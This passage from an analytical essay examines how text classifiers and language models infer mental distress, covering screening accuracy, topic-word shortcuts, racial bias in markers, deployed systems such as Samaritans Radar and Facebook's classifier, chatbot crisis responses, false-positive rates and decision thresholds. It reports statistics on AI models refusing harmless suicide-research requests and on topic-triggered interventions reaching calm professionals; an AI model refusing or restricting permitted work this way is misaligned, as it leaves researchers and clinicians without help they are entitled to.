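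The models had to write a short rationale and then answer yes or no for each disorder. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%, but the low rates of illness inflate these figures. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for anxiety, 72%, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 73%. For depression, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 86%, and the same program would have scored 85%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, never exceeded 0.38.

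Zhu and colleagues investigated the missed cases by counting mentions of symptoms, impaired functioning, and protective circumstances (such as coping well or having support) in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales. The table gives the average counts for participants who had the disorder.

| Disorder and type of expression | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, symptoms | 3.52 | 4.20 |
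| Anxiety, protective circumstances | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| PTSD, symptoms | 4.67 | 6.34 |
| PTSD, protective circumstances | 1.00 | 1.17 |

The rationales for missed cases contained more symptom words. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model gave less weight to symptoms when a participant also described coping or support. The difference in protective expressions was statistically significant for anxiety (p = .039) but not for PTSD (p = .383), so this explanation has better support for anxiety. They caution that a rationale is only generated text and does not show how the model reached its answer.

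A simpler explanation for the symptom counts is that they include symptoms the rationales denied. The researchers matched keywords and describe no way of handling negation. Their example of a rationale for a "no" answer states that there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment", which includes three symptoms from the keyword list. If rationales for "no" often do this, the count treats denied symptoms as evidence of illness, the same mistake as treating "I have never had depression" as a disclosure.

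The full results fit this explanation. Across all participants, the model answered "yes" less often for anxiety, depression and PTSD when its rationales contained more symptom words, but the number of symptom words had almost no relation to the clinicians' diagnoses. Protective expressions were associated with fewer diagnoses as well as fewer "yes" answers, so the model may have been right to give them some weight. Only reading the rationales would show how many missed cases involved symptoms that the model recognised and then discounted.

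### Before and after a diagnosis is announced

If topic words are evidence of illness, they might become more common as people approach a diagnosis. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, published in August 2026, examined 89,605 posts by 739 Reddit users who had disclosed one of eight conditions. The researchers removed each user's disclosure post and sorted the rest by how long before or after the disclosure they appeared. They then searched for expressions of difficulties typical of the disclosed condition, such as low mood for depression, and for ten broader themes.

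For six conditions, expressions of difficulty were most common in the month before disclosure. The peak came earlier for PTSD and earliest for borderline personality disorder. But when the researchers compared the same people six to twelve months before disclosure and in the last month before it, they found no statistically significant difference for any condition. The expressions also did not fade after people announced a diagnosis, and for four conditions they were most common then.

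A theme called "Seeking Clinical Explanations", which covers diagnoses, therapy, medication and names of symptoms, changed more consistently, so the clearest change was in the topic. This theme had the largest change of any for five conditions. Between the first nine months and the last three months of the year before disclosure, it rose by 2.8 percentage points for PTSD and 13.7 for borderline personality disorder.

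That is some support for keeping topic words, but it is hard to tell what the words are evidence of. A person who is about to announce a diagnosis has probably been seeing doctors, and would write about them whether or not the illness was getting worse. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often people without a diagnosis write the same things, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that leads to false inferences. The keyword search for themes was also unreliable. Where human coders agreed about a match, they judged it correct only 48% of the time. Only 23 users had disclosed borderline personality disorder, the condition with the largest rise.

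The study cites earlier research by Laura Biester and colleagues that did include matched controls, though only for depression. Expressions of anxiety and sadness increased before people stated their diagnosis, then fell towards the controls' level. Emotional language may therefore follow the course of an illness, unlike talk of diagnoses, but the two studies used different measures.

The August study, like Harrigian and Dredze, warns that models trained on disclosures may learn what people choose to reveal, not the illness itself. It also opposes using such language to identify individuals as "pre-disclosure".

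### When "I" is not a sign of depression

Removing topic words does not guarantee that the remaining cues work for everyone. Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the best-known linguistic signs of depression, and it is unrelated to topic. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested this sign on the Facebook posts of 868 people in the United States who had completed a depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were White, matched on age and gender.

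White participants with more severe depression used "I" more. Black participants used it more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with depression. A model that treats "I" as a sign of depression could therefore overestimate depression in Black users while failing to identify which of them have it. Expressions of self-criticism, worthlessness and despair were also related to depression only among White participants.

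The researchers then trained separate models on each group's posts. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported severity.

| Training posts | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A shortage of Black people in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better on them. Rai told Penn Today that a model might need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's posts, or that Black people might not show signs of depression on social media. Rai and colleagues also mention signs they did not measure, such as tone of voice.

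De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the results may reflect the setting, because Facebook posts are highly public. He expects Black people, who may face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness, to save such feelings for more private conversations.

The topic of a story can affect whether its language indicates depression. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that depressive symptoms were related to how people described negative events in their lives, but not to how they described positive ones. So a classifier may need to account for the topic to interpret emotional language correctly.

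### Two questions, two rules

Much of the dispute over topic words comes from treating two questions as one. Whether a post discloses distress is a question about the text. Whether to offer its writer screening, such as a short questionnaire, is a decision about a person under uncertainty, and weak evidence can be enough if the offer does little harm. If p is the probability that the person is distressed, an offer is worthwhile when

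p > cost of an unnecessary offer / (cost of an unnecessary offer + benefit of a needed one)

Suppose the benefit is nine times the harm, so the threshold is 10%. On the charity's website, a neurologist and a visitor each post a calm, factual sentence about Parkinson's. Neither writes "I can't cope". We again assume that this phrase is equally common among distressed staff and distressed visitors, and equally rare among staff and visitors who aren't distressed. The probability of distress is then 1.4% for the neurologist and 54.5% for the visitor.

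| | Does this post disclose distress? | Should this person be offered screening? |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of the disease name** | Ignore it | Weigh it according to who is writing |
| **Use of "I can't cope"** | Require this or similar evidence about the writer | Treat it as strong evidence, but do not require it |
| **Neurologist's calm post** | No | No (1.4%) |
| **Visitor's calm post** | No | Yes (54.5%) |
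| **How to check the answer** | Have people read the post | Assess the person |

If the charity doesn't know who wrote the posts, it gives both writers a 9.0% probability of distress. That is below the threshold, so the charity avoids making the neurologist an unnecessary offer, but it also makes no offer to the visitor, who is more likely than not to be distressed.

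## What happens when a false inference is acted on?

An unneeded offer of screening does little harm, but the same mistaken inference can lead to an email to the writer's friends or a visit from the police. Organisations have run systems that respond to text in these ways since at least 2014, and some have published accounts of what went wrong.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free Twitter add-on that scanned tweets from the accounts a user followed. If a tweet contained a listed phrase, Radar emailed the user a link to it and advice on offering support. According to *UK charity launches app to scan for suicidal tweets* (2014), the phrases included "hate myself", "need someone to talk to", "help me" and "depressed". Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving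 mobile app* explains that the phrases drew on a lexicon of suicidal language that researchers had compiled with text mining and machine learning.

A psychiatrist who tweeted about a drug trial with depressed teenagers would have used one of these phrases. Digiday (2014) reported that 3,000 people had signed up within days and that Radar was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, or over 500 per user. It also cited The Register, a technology news site, as reporting that only 4% of the flagged tweets had been validated as genuine.

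An alert that nobody validated is not necessarily false, but if the other 96% were all false alarms, Radar sent 24 false alerts for every correct one. Some people also wrote jokes to provoke the app, such as a tweet about smooth jazz that ended with the app's hashtag, which would have lowered the share of genuine alerts.

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that people mocked the app for its false alarms, and Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help* lists the high error rate as one of the objections. But Samaritans gives other reasons for the suspension, namely that nobody had asked the monitored people for consent, that they might have begun to censor their tweets, and that bullies could have used the alerts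 to find out when someone was vulnerable.

A more accurate algorithm would not have resolved these objections, because a correct alert is even more useful to a bully than a false one. Radar also never notified the people it monitored. A psychiatrist would have learned that followers had received a false alert about them only if a follower mentioned it, so any harm to dispassionate authors would have been hard to document.

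### Facebook's suicide prevention classifier

Facebook also began with a list of phrases. Dan Reidenberg, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit SAVE, told The Ringer (2017) that he had helped the company choose phrases such as "I want to kill myself" because the word "suicide" alone produced many false positives. Longer phrases did not solve the problem. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) gives the example of someone who writes "just wanna kill myself" about having so much homework.

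The engineers therefore trained a classifier, the first version of which gave weights to short pieces of text. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that the model at first flagged so many harmless posts that it was useless as a filter for the company's human reviewers.

The cause was much the same as in the invented Parkinson's corpus. The team had few suicidal posts and used every other post on Facebook as negative examples. Very few of those contained "kill myself", so the phrase alone separated the two classes almost perfectly. The team then found better negative examples among posts that users had reported as suicidal but trained reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk. Many of these used the same words figuratively. This is the remedy of adding counterexamples on the same topic, which Facebook's review process had already labelled.

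Card reports that training became more precise but gives no error rates. The new negative examples were posts that had worried someone enough to report them, so they probably included many jokes about homework and few summaries of suicide research.

Facebook's classifier also used evidence from outside the post. It considered the time and day, as well as comments such as "Tell me where you are", which tended to appear under posts by people in imminent danger. These cues may protect a dispassionate author, since few people would ask a researcher where she is after she shares a paper. However, their influence was limited. Facebook attributes 80% of the importance in its best classifier to features of the text, including the comments.

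If a reviewer agreed that the writer was at risk, Facebook showed the writer options for support and, in serious cases, could contact the local authorities. By September 2018, it had worked with first responders on more than 1,000 wellness checks that began with its detection system. Card does not state how many of those people were in danger, so the number of unnecessary visits is unknown. Facebook has since added a notice to both of its descriptions of the system that they may be outdated.

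A critic quoted in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) feared that people would stop talking openly if they expected a visit from the police. Facebook responded to calls for more detail by arguing that releasing it could help people game the system. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law review article, lists other risks of such systems that it considers understudied, including stigma, unnecessary confinement and violent confrontations with police. All of these harms are plausible for a dispassionate author wrongly flagged by Facebook, but they are undocumented.

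### What chatbot developers do when they detect distress

Chatbot developers face the same problem in private conversations, and their mildest response is a message about where to find help. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes automated systems that show a banner with helplines on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The banner is meant for users who may be suicidal, want to help someone else, or are working on fiction that centres on suicide, so showing it to such a novelist is not a false positive by the company's definition.

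That definition is reasonable for a banner that the user can dismiss. Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it, and that once the banner has appeared, it does not reappear for about two hours. The same definition would be misleading in a statistic. An estimate of the number of suicidal users based on the number of banners would include every novelist and worried friend who had seen one.

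A second response is to change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch may happen when conversations "touch on sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch applies to one message at a time, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

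The rule, as Turley words it, depends on the topic rather than the user's state of mind. A clinician who asks about suicide risk after surgery raises a sensitive topic, so switching her to another model would follow the rule even though she is calm. How much the switch harms her depends on whether the other model answers her question as well as the first would.

An inference can also outlast the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that a model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. If the lowest score was 1, this could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored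 4 and the rest scored 5, or that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The average therefore doesn't show how often a summary is badly wrong, and a false note about a novelist could make ChatGPT more cautious with her the next day.

OpenAI also tested whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. But people who write about suicide for their work are the most likely to receive a false note, and everyday chats include few of them.

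The most serious response that OpenAI describes for adults is to notify someone the user has chosen. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this works. If an automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI sends a notification only if they agree that there may be a serious risk. The notification contains no transcript, and OpenAI concedes that it may not always reflect what the user is experiencing.

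Unlike Radar, this feature requires consent from the person it monitors. OpenAI's alerts to parents of teenagers similarly favor false alarms over silence. In *Introducing parental controls*, the company accepts that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and says it is working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if it cannot reach a parent.

### How many of the alarms are false?

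OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it must tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases, but it does not publish a false positive rate. It estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) puts this at over 1.2 million people, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

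Even a very low error rate would distort such an estimate. If the system had wrongly counted 400,000 novelists, researchers and others among the 1.2 million, its false positive rate would be only 0.05%, but a third of the people in the estimate would not belong there.

In a post on user well-being, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. This suggests that researchers could usually get an answer from these models, which Anthropic has since replaced. These rates don't measure how often the banner appeared, because a separate classifier triggers it. The test also included ambiguous requests, such as fiction, but the post gives no separate result for them.

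*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) counts the false alarms a language model raised when judging conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the model's judgments and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55% and its false positive rate was 0.8% (5 of 594).

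This is a good result for a rare condition, but six real cases are too few to measure recall well (the 95% confidence interval is 54% to 100%). Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Ash's users come for mental health support, so the sample probably contained few people writing about suicide professionally.

The same study illustrates how the threshold for flagging a conversation affects clinicians' workload. The language model judged every conversation four times. In a September sample of 10,000, the researchers flagged a conversation if at least one judgement was positive. After they excluded those the company's own safety classifier had already caught, clinicians had to read 276 and confirmed 45 (16%). In a December sample of the same size, the researchers required three positive judgements, and clinicians had to read only 68 and confirmed 35 (51%). Some of this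 change may come from differences between the two months.

Detection systems can also be wrong about how serious a case is. Krishnan and colleagues had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels. The lowest level held 127 posts without a clear personal risk, such as advice to others, shared resources and general remarks about suicide. These posts are the closest in this collection to the writing of dispassionate authors. The other levels were passive suicidal thoughts, active thoughts with signs such as access to a method, and an attempt or immediate danger.

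OpenAI's moderation service, which companies use to filter harmful content, separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 score of 0.860. But its average F1 score across all four levels was only 0.395, because it assigned the most severe level too often. Language models given a prompt with the psychiatrist's definition of each level reached 0.562 without further training. The psychiatrist who wrote the prompt also labelled the posts, which may have raised the models' scores.

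Each level calls for a different response, from making resources available to sending emergency services. Krishnan and colleagues warn that a system that can't distinguish the levels may treat every disclosure as an emergency and exhaust the services that people in real danger need.

### Researchers, novelists and clinicians

None of these measurements counts researchers, novelists or clinicians separately. The developers' documents show that such people can trigger a response, and that Anthropic sometimes intends its banner to appear for them. The documents don't show how often these people trigger a response or what harm it does them.

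User complaints are weak evidence on this point. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user writes that helpline messages appear even when a conversation is clearly autobiographical, and that they increase the user's distress and anger. Nobody has verified this account, and someone writing about their own life is not a neutral source. Still, it suggests that an unneeded help message can make some people feel worse.

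### What the law requires

Some laws now require companies to check for suicidal thoughts among users. California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. As Krishnan and colleagues summarise it, operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services and, from July 2027, report to the state every year. New York's companion chatbot law also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services. These duties set no limit on false alarms, so a company that is unsure where to set its threshold for flagging users has a legal reason to choose a low one.

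The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts emotion recognition and bans most uses of it at work and in schools. But it defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A program that infers an employee's distress only from the words in her emails falls outside this definition, although other parts of the Act, such as the rules for software that evaluates workers, may cover it.

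EU data protection law gives such an employee more protection. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has extended the rule for sensitive data to information that an organisation only infers, and held in a 2023 case about Meta that the rule applies whether or not the information is correct. People also have the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, but they can use this right only if they know the data exist.

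### When is it worth acting?

The two possible errors have different costs. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false positive, C_FN the cost of failing to act for someone who is distressed, and p the probability that the person is distressed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) · C_FP, and that of doing nothing is p · C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The 10% threshold for offering screening came from this rule, with C_FN nine times as large as C_FP. The ratios in the next table are also invented, but they show how much the threshold changes with the response.

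| Response | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a missed case | C_FP : C_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help message | An irrelevant message | A person in danger sees no helpline | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Human review | Loss of privacy, and a longer wait for others | Nobody notices the danger | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Entry in a medical file | A wrong diagnosis that may mislead later clinicians | The clinician lacks a clue but can still ask | 3 : 1 | 75% |
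| Employment or insurance decision | A lost job or policy | Falls mainly on the employer or insurer | Rule does not fit | None |

The rule does not fit the last row because it holds only when acting on a correct inference does no harm. An employer who rejects an applicant for being depressed harms her even if the inference is right, and any benefit goes to the employer, so a more accurate classifier would not solve the problem.

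A shortcut makes the rule fail because it produces the wrong p. Suppose a clinic receives messages with the same make-up as the posts on the invented charity website and screens them with the classifier trained on the support-forum corpus. The classifier assigns a 96.6% probability of distress to a calm message that names Parkinson's, when the true probability is 9.0%.

For a help message, the error doesn't change the decision, because the classifier's probability and the true one are both above the 1% threshold. For an entry in the medical file, it reverses the decision, because the classifier's probability is above the 75% threshold and the true one is far below it. At the true probability of 9%, the expected loss is 0.91 × 3 = 2.73 if the clinic makes the entry and 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 if it does not. The inflated probability therefore leads the clinic to choose the option with about 30 times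 the expected loss.

The same score can therefore be good enough for showing a banner but dangerous in a person's file, so reusing it for another purpose is risky. A false entry could plausibly harm a dispassionate author, since even a false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient, but such harm appears to be undocumented. Harm from an employment or insurance decision based on such a classifier also appears to be undocumented. The false positives that Sakib and colleagues and Ronaghi and colleagues counted occurred in tests and did not enter anyone's medical record.

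The clinic can correct p by checking the classifier on its own messages. If clinicians assessed the writers of 200 randomly chosen messages that scored 96.6%, they would find about 18 who were distressed, and the clinic could replace that score with 9%. But if messages from patients and researchers share a score, the corrected figure will be wrong for both groups, so the clinic would have to check each group separately.
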